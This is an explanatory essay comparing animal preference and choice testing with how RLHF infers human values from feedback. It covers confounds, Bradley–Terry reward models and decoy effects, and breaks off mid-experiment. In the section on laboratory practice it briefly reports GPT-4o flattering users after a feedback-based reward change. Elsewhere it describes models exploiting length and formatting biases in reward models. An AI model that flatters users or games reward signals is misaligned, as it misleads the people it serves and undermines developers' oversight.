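# What animal preference research teaches about inferring human values with AI

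## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, in animals and in AI training

Animal preference research is a branch of animal welfare science that studies what animals want. Since animals cannot tell us, researchers watch what the animals choose, how hard they will work to get something and what they try to avoid. The method dates from the early 1970s, and researchers have mostly used it for practical questions about farms and laboratories, such as which floor suits a hen or how bright a gerbil's cage should be.

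AI developers want chatbots and other AI systems to act in line with human values, a goal researchers call alignment, but nobody has managed to write those values down in a form a machine could follow. Developers therefore infer part of what people value from their behaviour, such as which of two answers they pick, whether they click a thumbs-up, and whether they come back. These signals leave out much of what people value. Animal welfare scientists have spent fifty years working with this kind of evidence and finding out where it misleads.

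### The Brambell report and the idea of "asking" animals

In 1964 the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, a heavily researched attack on intensive farming. The book drew enormous publicity, and the RSPCA, an animal protection charity, pressed the government to respond. The government set up a committee to examine intensive livestock systems and advise whether the country needed welfare standards for them. According to *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society*, ministers gave the committee a narrow, technical brief to limit the chance of uncomfortable recommendations. The zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell chaired it, and its *Report of the Technical Committee to Enquire into the Welfare of Animals* (1965) soon became known as the Brambell report.

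The committee defined welfare broadly, as "both the physical and mental wellbeing of the animal" (quoted in Duncan, 1974). It added that anyone who assesses welfare must consider the scientific evidence about animals' feelings, including evidence from their behaviour. In *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*, Brambell (1967) rejected the simpler measure that many people favoured at the time, which was to assume that a calf gaining weight or a hen still laying could not be suffering. He pointed out that active people often put on weight when they are confined and idle for a period, and would hardly take this as proof of contentment.

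Brambell also said in that talk that nobody can measure another person's suffering. We judge it by analogy with our own, from how the person looks and behaves and from what they tell us. With an animal we have the same kinds of evidence except speech, so Brambell thought the two judgements differed in degree and not in kind. If that is right, speech gives us more evidence about people's suffering, but we still have to infer it.

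Another member of the committee, W. H. Thorpe, an ethologist (a scientist who studies animal behaviour), proposed studying animals' choices. Fraser and Matthews (1997), in *Preference and Motivation Testing*, credit Thorpe's appendix to the report with setting much of the agenda for the new field. The appendix covered signs of stress and pain, motivations that confinement might thwart, and animals' cognitive abilities, and it raised the possibility of "asking" animals which surroundings they preferred.

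Thorpe's example was a chance observation. In early 1964 a group of African buffalo were living in a part of Kenya that could no longer support them. Their captors held them for a time in pens much like those of domestic cattle, then released them in Nairobi National Park. Towards nightfall the buffalo returned to where people lived and tried to get into the paddocks, and one tried to walk through the French windows of the park director's office. Thorpe supposed that the park, which smelled of lion, seemed far worse to them than their cramped but comfortable pens. Thorpe thought the buffalo could show which conditions they preferred because they had lived in both, which most farm animals have not.

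The buffalo's behaviour is clear, but it fits several different preferences. They may have preferred the pens in general, only at night, or only until the park became familiar. Later researchers would spend decades on this difficulty. Fraser and Matthews warn specifically against treating a temporary reaction to something unfamiliar as a lasting preference.

Hughes and Black ran the first experiment of this kind on a farm welfare question in 1973, testing one of the committee's recommendations. The committee believed that a hen's foot could not grip "chicken wire", a thin hexagonal netting, well, so it recommended a heavier rectangular mesh for cage floors. Hughes and Black put hens in cages with a different floor in each half and recorded how long the birds spent on each side. The hens had no strong preferences, but on the whole they leaned towards the chicken wire. Their choices did not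 show how the netting affected their feet in the long run.

### Tests of preference and of motivation

The floor experiment was a preference test, or choice test, which offers an animal two or more options and records which it picks, approaches first or spends longest with. A motivation test measures how much work, time or discomfort an animal will accept to obtain or avoid something. For example, because hens prefer a floor covered with litter to bare wire, Dawkins and Beardsley (whose 1986 work Fraser and Matthews describe) tested whether hens would learn to peck a key or break a light beam to reach a cage with litter. Researchers call a learned action like this an operant task. A hen that learns it must have more than a trivial interest in reaching the litter.

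Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, define motivation operationally as an animal's tendency to perform a behaviour, but say that researchers understand it as reflecting the animal's desire. Researchers can observe only the tendency, so even using a basic term like "motivation" in this sense involves inferring the desire.

Welfare, meanwhile, means how well an individual's life is going. Fraser and Matthews divide it into two components:

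- **Feelings:** reasonable freedom from prolonged or intense pain, discomfort and frustration, together with positive experiences such as comfort and contentment.
- **Biological functioning:** freedom from disease, injury, malnutrition and other threats to normal health and survival.

Dawkins, an Oxford biologist who ran several of the early hen experiments, writes that animal welfare is no harder or easier to define than human welfare, by which we mean good health and generally positive emotions (Dawkins, 2005). In *What Do Animals Want?*, Dawkins prefers to ask whether animals are healthy and have what they want, which scientists can check without first solving the problem of consciousness. This standard is workable, but it depends heavily on finding out correctly what the animals want.

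Critics began to question preference tests almost as soon as the first results appeared. Fraser and Matthews sort the debate into three questions that a researcher has to answer before using a test to say anything about welfare:

1. Does the experiment capture the animal's preference?
2. How strong is the preference?
3. Does satisfying it promote the animal's welfare?

A short trial samples an animal's preferences at one moment, but they shift with age, experience, time of day and what the animal is doing. Researchers therefore replaced many of the brief maze trials of the 1970s with video or electronic monitoring over days or weeks. They also need separate evidence of how strong a preference is, because a choice alone looks the same whether little or much depends on it. Fraser and Matthews compare a preference for grapes over cherries, where being deprived of grapes matters little, with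 a preference for living in a house over living in a dungeon.

They conclude that the environments animals prefer will often, but not always, be good for their welfare. They expect exceptions particularly when the options involve something the animal cannot sense, understand or respond to emotionally, and when the animal has to weigh a benefit now against a disadvantage later.

### How AI developers learn from human choices

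A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a vast body of text to produce more text. That alone does not make its answers helpful or honest. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people's recorded judgements favour. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, set out the usual procedure, which runs as follows:

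1. Developers train the model on a set of good example answers, so that it starts from reasonable behaviour.
2. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person (an annotator) picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
3. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Answers like those that people picked should score higher.
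4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

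P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. This means people are predicted to pick A 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference affects the result.

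Training runs this calculation in reverse, starting from the choices and looking for scores that make them probable. In the example, the scores already gave A a 73% chance, so if an annotator picks A, training widens the gap only a little. If the annotator picks B, which had a 27% chance, training raises B's score and lowers A's by nearly three times as much.

The formula has no separate term for how much people care, so strength of preference affects the scores only through how often people pick each option. If 73 people in 100 pick A, the scores are about 1 apart, and if 95 pick it, they are about 3 apart. A hundred people who all mildly prefer A will therefore produce a larger gap than a divided group in which many care intensely. Similarly, Fraser and Matthews write that an animal preference test can detect a consistent preference even when it is slight.

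A 73% majority is also ambiguous in itself. It could come from a hundred people who are each somewhat unsure, or from 73 people who always want answers like A and 27 who never do. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ, pairwise choices cannot reveal the underlying groups, and that developers would need people to rank three or more answers. The survey lists a further problem with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also tend to prefer A to C. Real preferences sometimes run in a circle, for instance when accuracy decides one comparison and tone decides the next. (A closely related assumption, Luce's choice axiom, holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer.)

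These details matter because the last step of training turns score gaps into behaviour. Developers train the model to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier version of the model, and a number, β, sets how heavy the penalty is. In the ideal solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the earlier model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β). If the earlier model wrote the two answers above equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, the same 73 to 27 split as in the human choices. With β at 0.1, it writes A about 22,000 times as often. Without the penalty, the ideal solution is to always give the top-scoring answer. Researchers call this preference collapse because minority preferences vanish from the model's behaviour.

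Several newer methods shorten the procedure. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the paired choices. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so the same questions about what a choice means remain. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer instead of paired choices.

### What the laboratories use now

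Paired choices, good-or-bad labels, star ratings, clicks and continued use are sparse feedback, a few coarse signals from which developers must infer much richer values. Companies use these signals in different ways. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it tries out a promising new model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Here, user behaviour helps the company judge a model it has already trained.

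Developers can also train models on user behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered its users, and the company withdrew it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI evidently trains on a mixture of signals, and the balance between them affects the result. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) describes the thumb ratings as one way of teaching models how to apply the company's written principles.

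Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives written principles a larger role. *Claude’s constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for Claude, and Anthropic says that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles during training to critique and revise its own responses, so that the company does not rely solely on human feedback. This is one form of what developers call AI feedback. Anthropic still uses human signals, and its summary for a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, notes that the training data may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

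So the comparison with animal experiments applies to part of how these companies train their models, and probably to a smaller part at Anthropic than the textbook account of RLHF suggests. People can state a value directly in a written principle, so no one has to infer it from behaviour. But principles are general, and a company still has to find out whether a particular answer served the person who asked.

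### The steps from behaviour to welfare

Fraser and Matthews's questions imply a chain of inferences. It helps to add a link for pleasure, because an individual can be strongly drawn to something (wanting) without enjoying it much (liking). The table shows the chain for a hen choosing between two floors and a person choosing between two answers.

| Inference | Hen | Person |
|---|---|---|
| From behaviour to preference | She spends more time on the litter, so she prefers it. | The person picks answer A, so the person prefers it. |
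| From preference to strength | She works hard to reach the litter, so it matters to her. | Most people pick A, so A deserves a much higher score. |
| From strength to pleasure | It matters to her, so she enjoys it. | A scores highly, so people enjoy it or find it satisfying. |
| From pleasure to welfare | She enjoys it, so her life goes better with it. | People are satisfied, so A is good for them. |

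Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones hold. Neither Fraser and Matthews nor Raheja and Pochhi compare their own field with the other, so the parallel is an inference from two separate bodies of work. The parallel is also limited. A welfare scientist who has shown only that hens prefer litter can publish that finding and leave others to find out whether litter is good for the hens, but RLHF training goes ahead without the later steps. It raises the score whether the score reflects people's welfare or just their first impressions.

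The most obvious other difference is that people can explain their choices. An annotator could say that answer A was more accurate but rather rude, and that the rudeness nearly made them choose B. A paired choice records only that they chose A. Developers who rely on paired choices alone are choosing to go without such explanations, which animal scientists could never collect.

Animal experimenters, on the other hand, usually know far more about each individual and each option. Fraser and Matthews describe a study that tracked gerbils electronically for 48 hours at a time as they moved between brighter and darker compartments, and another that kept sows for three weeks in an apparatus with several kinds of floor. An AI developer may have a single judgement by one person on a given pair of answers. Developers make up for this with a large number of people and requests, which is good for estimating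 averages and much less so for learning what any one person values. Most of the answers that the finished model gives will be ones that no annotator has seen, so the reward model has to generalise. Raheja and Pochhi count this as one of two approximations built into standard RLHF. (The other is the conversion of paired choices into single scores.)

The hen also experiences the result of her choice, at least for a while, because she stands on the floor she picked. A paid annotator compares two answers, but someone else will act on the advice. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up is closer to the hen's position, but often clicks before finding out whether the advice worked.

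### Earlier attempts to connect the two fields

A few writers have already connected animal welfare science with AI alignment, mainly to benefit animals. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche (2021) argued that AI systems should align with the interests of animals as well as people, and that animal welfare science offered a way to identify those interests. Ziesche wrote that nobody had yet linked that science to the alignment problem. From the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible alignment targets, Ziesche matched behavioural indicators to "revealed preferences" (the preferences an individual's behaviour shows) and physiological indicators, such as measures of stress, to the individual's interests or wellbeing. Ziesche also repeated Gabriel's concern that revealed preferences may rest on incomplete information or harm the individual who has them, which is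 close to Fraser and Matthews's question about welfare.

A later paper, *AI Alignment*, whose authors include Ziesche and the philosopher Peter Singer, makes the moral case at greater length. It argues that alignment proposals largely disregard animals and that we should prevent harm to them where doing so is not a significant burden. Its argument concerns whose interests count, and it does not address whether the mistakes of animal preference research might recur when AI systems infer people's values.

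Ziesche's main practical proposal, which bears on that question, is to give AI systems raw data on animals' behaviour and physiology and let them find the patterns, possibly with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Ziesche wants the data raw because people have a stake in meat, milk and land, which tends to make their conclusions about animals self-serving. The worry about bias is fair, but raw data would remove only some of it. Franks (2019), in *What do animals want?*, argues that preference experiments are never neutral, because researchers' assumptions shape them before the animal responds. Researchers decide how to house the animals, which options to offer and what to record. All of those decisions would affect what an AI system inferred from the results, much as restricting each annotator to the two answers on the screen affects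 what a reward model learns.

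## What a choice test measures

The simplest choice test uses a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left and a right turn, each leading to a different option. The experimenter records which way the animal turns, then leaves it with its choice for a few minutes before the next trial. Other tests connect two or more cages and let the animal move between them. *Evaluating enrichment approach 2*, guidance from the NC3Rs, a British centre for reducing and refining animal experiments, describes two cages joined by a tube. Both have food, water and litter, but one is more brightly lit. The experimenter measures how long the animals stay in each cage, how often they enter it, or both. Some experiments record only which option an animal approaches first.

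These measures can give different results. An animal may go first to whatever is new and then settle somewhere else. Total time can also mislead, because it combines activities the animal does for different reasons. The gerbils tracked for 48 hours clearly preferred dim light for sleeping, but not at other times. In work by Nicol that Fraser and Matthews describe, hens with a choice of cage sizes always spent some time in the sizes they favoured less. Nicol suggested that preferences might vary between birds or over time, or that hens might just move about and check on their surroundings.

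In the lighting example, the cages differ in only one respect, so a clear result has one likely explanation. Most choices that matter on a farm are between options that differ in several ways. If an animal reliably picks one option, the experimenter still doesn't know which feature attracted it. Researchers call features that vary together "confounded."

Hughes and Black's flooring experiment had a mild form of this problem, because chicken wire and the mesh that the Brambell committee recommended differ in both wire thickness and hole shape. The hens slightly preferred the chicken wire, which helps in choosing between those two floors, at least in the short term. But the result does not show whether they responded to the thickness, the shape or something else, so it gives little guidance about a new kind of floor.

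### Hens, cages and outdoor runs

In *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, Dawkins (1977) first gave hens free access for 12 hours to a battery cage (the small wire cage used in intensive egg production) and a larger pen. The hens spent considerable time in the cage and showed no preference for either, although many people had assumed that any hen would leave a battery cage if it could. Dawkins suggested that the hens may not have found the two very different, since both were indoors and the pen was mainly larger, with wood shavings on the floor.

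Dawkins then used a T-maze, where turning one way put the hen in a battery cage and turning the other way put it in an outdoor run, each for five minutes. This time the hens tended to choose the run. The T-maze forced a decision, whereas free access lets a hen wander, but Dawkins had also replaced the indoor pen with an outdoor run. The two experiments therefore cannot show which change made the difference.

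Whether hens chose the run also depended heavily on where they had lived. Hens from cages tended to pick the cage in their first trials, but a few minutes in the run were enough to change this. Hens that had lived outside chose the run consistently and by a wide margin. An experimenter who stopped after the first few trials would have reported that caged hens prefer cages, when the birds were probably avoiding an unfamiliar place.

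Dawkins (1978), in *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage*, later tested cage size and flooring separately, and found that hens preferred a larger cage to a smaller one and a grass floor to a wire floor. Dawkins then offered them a small cage with grass and a larger one with wire, and they chose the small cage with grass. The floor therefore mattered more to them than the difference in size, which the earlier choices could not have shown because each tested only one feature. From this, Dawkins concluded that farmers might improve cages considerably even where they could not add much space.

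### Sows, stalls and straw

Two experiments on sows about to give birth show how easily an apparatus can add a feature that nobody meant to test. Both tested whether sows prefer a narrow or a wide enclosure. Baxter put four solid, parallel partitions in the middle of a large room to form three stalls, 550, 950 and 1,350 mm wide and open at both ends. The sows used the narrowest stall most often, and Baxter concluded that they preferred small spaces for giving birth. Phillips and colleagues built three stalls, 450, 750 and 1,200 mm wide, that radiated from a central area. Their sows very strongly preferred the widest.

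The two ranges of width overlap almost completely, so the widths tested probably do not explain the conflict. Fraser and Matthews offer two other explanations. In Baxter's room, the solid walls of a narrow stall hid the sow better, and she may have chosen it for the cover. A sow could also walk straight through Baxter's stalls but had to back out of the others, which is presumably harder in a narrow one. Either way, each team measured a real choice but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about width.

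With straw, the reason for the choice changes even though the material stays the same. Fraser tried in 1985 to find out whether pigs prefer pens with straw bedding to pens with bare concrete, and got very inconsistent results. Later work explained why:

- When foraging, pigs are strongly attracted to straw.
- When using a feed or water dispenser, they hardly care whether straw is there.
- When resting, they prefer a straw bed in a cool environment and avoid one in a warm environment.
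- Just before giving birth, when sows normally build nests, their preference for straw rises sharply.

Pigs' average preference for straw depends on the weather, their stage of life and what they were doing during the test, so two careful experiments can get opposite answers. Fraser and Matthews recommend studying what the preference depends on instead of asking only whether it exists. A farmer deciding whether to buy straw might still want to know the average.

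### Separating the reasons for a choice

Fraser and Matthews's first remedy is constructive replication, repeating the main features of an experiment with somewhat different methods. The sow experiments did this in effect, and their results disagreed, which exposed a problem that neither experiment would have revealed alone. If a preference persists when the apparatus changes, it is less likely to be a by-product of the apparatus.

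A simpler precaution is to swap the locations of the options, because an animal that always goes to the left-hand pen may like the pen itself rather than the bedding in it. In *Preference testing of substrates by growing pigs*, Beattie, Walker and Sneddon compared seven materials, including straw, peat and concrete, by offering groups of six pigs two materials at a time. The pigs had a week to get used to the pen, and after the second week the researchers swapped the two materials. Pigs that prefer a material should follow it to its new place.

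Researchers can also vary one feature at a time, which Fraser and Matthews call a serial factor approach. Phillips and colleagues did this with loading ramps for pigs, running separate experiments on slope, lighting, width and other features. The pigs had clear preferences about slope and about how well the surface gripped, but seemed indifferent to the other features. This is the clearest way to identify a cause, though it takes many experiments and can miss how features interact. For example, a pig might care about lighting only on a steep ramp.

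The alternative is to offer many options that differ in many ways and use statistics to find which features best predict the choices. Farmer and Christison tested young pigs on a variety of floors and measured each floor's grip, heat loss and roughness. Weaned pigs tended to choose floors with good grip, while very young piglets chose floors that would not draw heat from their bodies. Results like these let a designer predict how pigs will respond to an untested floor. But the method works only if the features vary somewhat independently. If every floor with good grip had also been warm, no analysis could have separated the effect of grip from the effect of warmth.

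The test itself can also distort the results. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, note that handling a mouse and getting it used to a maze may affect what it does there, so they consider tests in the home cage especially meaningful.

Turner, Whittaker and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Test Design in Applied Animal Settings*, reviewed 74 papers on captive animals in places such as zoos, farms and homes. Most of the studies involved carnivores or primates, and researchers tested food most often. People often use these tests to choose training rewards or items to enrich an enclosure, where confounding may do little harm. A trainer who needs a treat that works doesn't need to know whether the animal likes its taste or its texture. The reason for the animal's choice matters when someone wants to predict how it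 will respond to something new. Turner and colleagues also found that researchers still have a poor understanding of how preferences change over time.

### Length, formatting and tone in human feedback

A person comparing two chatbot answers is much like a hen choosing between a cage and a run. One answer may be more accurate but also longer, friendlier and better laid out. The recorded choice does not show which of these differences decided it, and a reward model can use any of them to predict the next choice. The parallel with animal experiments is an inference, because none of the studies of human feedback below draws it.

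Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, lets people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of these votes across 116 models, using a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for features of presentation. Taken alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold type, roughly a typical gap between two answers, raised an answer's odds of winning by 27%. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold type would win about 56% of the time.

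But answers with a lot of bold type also tend to be longer and have more headings and lists. When the analysis included the other kinds of formatting, the figure for bold fell to 19%. When it also included length and language, the figure fell to 11%, or about 53 wins in 100. The figure for lists fell from 17% to under 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that the data cannot cleanly separate features that usually appear together, just as no one could separate warmth from grip if every warm floor gripped well. Variety of vocabulary, which had little to do with length, was a stronger predictor than bold, at about 17%, though it is debatable whether it counts as style or substance.

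The length of answers raises the same question. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. The survey did not ask about length, but length predicted the ratings better than any other feature the researchers measured. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative.

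This could be a bias, but half of the answers in PRISM were 57 words or shorter, and a longer answer may well be more useful at that size. Some people also wanted length for its own sake, while others wanted shorter answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in their later ratings, so their comments held information about length that their general priorities did not.

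The effect of length is not always large. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with minimal difference within most pairs. But even a small imbalance can matter, because training keeps adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight bias towards longer answers.

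Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for influences without deciding in advance what they would be. For each of seven datasets, they trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference in words, and then estimated how it affected an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public voting site similar to Compar:IA, headings, lists and bold raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. Reddit users favoured slang, while PRISM participants favoured a neutral, formal tone.

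One of their results closely resembles the pigs' indifference to straw at the water dispenser. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues doubted that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. After reading the examples, they concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who want to know about it.

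### The Deep Value Benchmark

Movva and colleagues could only estimate what lay behind the choices in existing data. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, built the confound deliberately, to see what language models infer from it. They paired "deep" values, such as justice or avoiding harm, with "shallow" features, such as formal or informal language. The test then had three steps:

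1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user always picks, say, an option that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language.
2. The researchers swap the pairing. One new option avoids harm but uses informal language, and the other promotes justice but uses formal language.
3. The model predicts which of these the user would pick.

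A model follows the value if it predicts the first new option and the style if it predicts the second. Random guessing would follow the value half the time. Across 104,725 predictions, the nine models tested by Ashkinaze and colleagues followed it only 30% of the time, and all nine scored below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, while telling them to go by the deeper value raised it from 30% to only 33%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may score differently.

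Forty examples helped no more than five. This is to be expected, because every example had the same confound, so adding more could not rule out either explanation. A model that followed the style was not strictly making a mistake, since both explanations fitted the user's choices perfectly, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable. They also ran three checks with human participants, but none asked people to work out the value from the examples alone, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30%. In the closest check, people who already knew the user's value predicted the matching choice 91% of the time.

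The benchmark does show which way these models leaned when the evidence was evenly balanced, which matters because they would probably lean the same way when serving a real person. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain things. If those doctors all happen to practise family medicine, the assistant might start recommending only family doctors.

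Dawkins resolved the same kind of ambiguity by letting the hens choose between the small cage with grass and the larger one with wire. In the benchmark, the model has to guess what the user would choose. An unsure assistant could likewise offer the user a choice between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who does not.

### Remedies already in use

AI researchers already use versions of several of the animal methods, most often the statistical one. LMArena has adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues built on its approach. *MedArena* (2026) similarly adjusts doctors' votes for length, headings, lists, bold text and citations. Chen and colleagues also adjusted for each answer's position, which serves the same purpose as swapping the pigs' bedding.

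Adjusting Compar:IA's rankings for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and one of them fell 48. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted rankings with outside tests of ability, they found no evidence that the adjustment had made the rankings more accurate measures of ability. A longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length can also remove some of the effect of quality. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

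Developers can also correct for length during training, either in the reward model or in the training objective. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) observes that in practice developers find and fix exploited features one at a time. But according to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models typically rely on several related features, so suppressing one pushes training towards the others. For example, a model penalised for length may use more bold type.

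Other researchers look for cases where style and preference conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of LMArena votes in which people chose the shorter of two answers, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these wrong. The test comes close to Dawkins's test of grass against space, because real people made the choices. But the set leaves out everyone who chose the longer answer, so it can expose a faulty reward model but can't show how often people choose substance over style.

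The closest equivalent to constructive replication is to reword the answers and check whether the preference persists. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences largely persisted when it did this on its own test set. Comparing datasets is another kind of replication, with less reassuring results. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that humour was associated with winning answers in two collections of human choices but with losing answers in PRISM.

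LMArena voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 such cases and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%, with no loss of overall performance. Reversing the votes may be good policy, but it overrules voters who apparently wanted what they chose, rather than correcting a confound. The equivalent in an animal study would be to record that hens chose the floor that was better for their feet when they had chosen the other one.

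These studies of human votes did not include an experiment like Phillips's with the ramps. They analysed answers as the models had written them, so they can show that bold type is associated with winning, but not that it causes people to vote for an answer. An experiment could settle this by showing some people an answer with bold type and others the same answer without it.

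## How the set of options changes the choice

Dawkins's hens chose a small cage with grass over a larger cage with wire. A farmer reading that result would probably assume that the hens would still favour the grass if a third cage were added. Most choice tests depend on a similar assumption, because the animal sees two or three options in the test and then lives somewhere that contains other things. Bateson (2004), in *Mechanisms of decision-making and the interpretation of choice tests*, observes that welfare researchers rarely discuss this assumption, and gathers evidence that animals looking for food sometimes violate it.

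### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the assumption its standard mathematical form in 1959. Each option has a value, V, and the chance of choosing an option is its own value divided by the total value of everything on offer:

P(A) = V(A) / (V(A) + V(B) + V(C) + …)

Suppose option A has a value of 1 and option B a value of 2. With only those two on offer, an animal picks B two-thirds of the time. If a third option, C, is added and is also worth 1, B's share falls to a half and A's to a quarter, but the animal still picks B twice as often as A. If C were worth 6, the shares would fall to two-ninths and one-ninth, and B's share would still be twice A's. Researchers call this the constant ratio rule.

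The Bradley–Terry model is the same axiom applied to two options. If an option's value is exp(score), Luce's formula gives exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The scores of 2 and 1 in the earlier example become values of about 7.4 and 2.7, and 7.4 out of 10.1 is again 73%.

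RLHF then applies the rule to every answer the model might write. In the ideal solution to the last step of training, the ratio between two answers' probabilities does not depend on any third answer. The trained model therefore follows a constant ratio rule by construction, whether or not people's choices do.

### Two ways the rule can fail

Bateson describes two failures, again starting with an animal that picks B over A two to one. In one, adding C reduces the share of either A or B by a larger proportion than the other's. The shares might become 20% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C, so the animal now picks B three times as often as A. Its relative preference has changed, although the shares of A and B have both fallen. This could happen because the animal values A and B differently when C is present, or because the values are fixed but the animal does not convert them into choices as Luce's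 formula describes.

In the other, more surprising failure, adding C raises A's share, say from 33% to 50%. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should never increase the share of an existing one. If every option had a fixed value, a new option could only take choices away from the others. Bateson concludes that an animal that violates regularity must be judging the options against each other.

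A worked example shows how this could happen. The options differ on two dimensions, such as comfort and freedom from dust for bedding. The table gives each option's score, with its rank in brackets.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two options** | | | |
| Dimension 1 | 40 (1st) | 20 (2nd) | |
| Dimension 2 | 20 (2nd) | 40 (1st) | |
| Total score | 60 | 60 | |
| Sum of ranks | 3 | 3 | |
| **Three options** | | | |
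| Dimension 1 | 40 (1st) | 20 (3rd) | 30 (2nd) |
| Dimension 2 | 20 (2nd) | 40 (1st) | 10 (3rd) |
| Total score | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Sum of ranks | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An animal that adds up the scores finds A and B equal with or without C. An animal that adds up the ranks finds them equal only until C is added. C comes between A and B on dimension 1, which pushes B down to third place there, and comes last on dimension 2, which leaves the ranks of A and B unchanged. A now has the better (lower) total, so the animal prefers A, although neither A nor B has changed.

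If C scored 10 and 30 instead of 30 and 10, the ranks would add up to 4 for A and 3 for B, and B would win. An experimenter who added a third bedding to make the test more thorough could therefore decide the winner without knowing it.

Marketing researchers use the term "decoy" for an option like C, which is worse than A in every way but better than B in one. Bateson cites an experiment in which Doyle and colleagues increased a shop's sales of an expensive brand of baked beans relative to its rival by also stocking smaller cans of the expensive brand that cost more per bean. Animals might compare ranks because this is easier than combining unlike qualities into a single value and usually leads to much the same choice.

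### Hummingbirds, jays, honeybees and starlings

Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, tried to create the decoy effect with sugar water. They gave 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta a plate of artificial flowers, with coloured rings to show what each flower held:

- The "target" held 15 microlitres of 40% sugar solution.
- The "competitor" held 45 microlitres of 30% solution.
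- The decoy held 10 microlitres of 35% solution, so it was worse than the target in both respects but stronger than the competitor.

Each bird chose between the target and the competitor in one treatment, and among the target, the competitor and the decoy in the other. The researchers used new colours for each treatment so that a bird could not carry over a habit. They analysed each bird's last 100 choices. If the birds compared ranks, adding the decoy should have increased their preference for the target.

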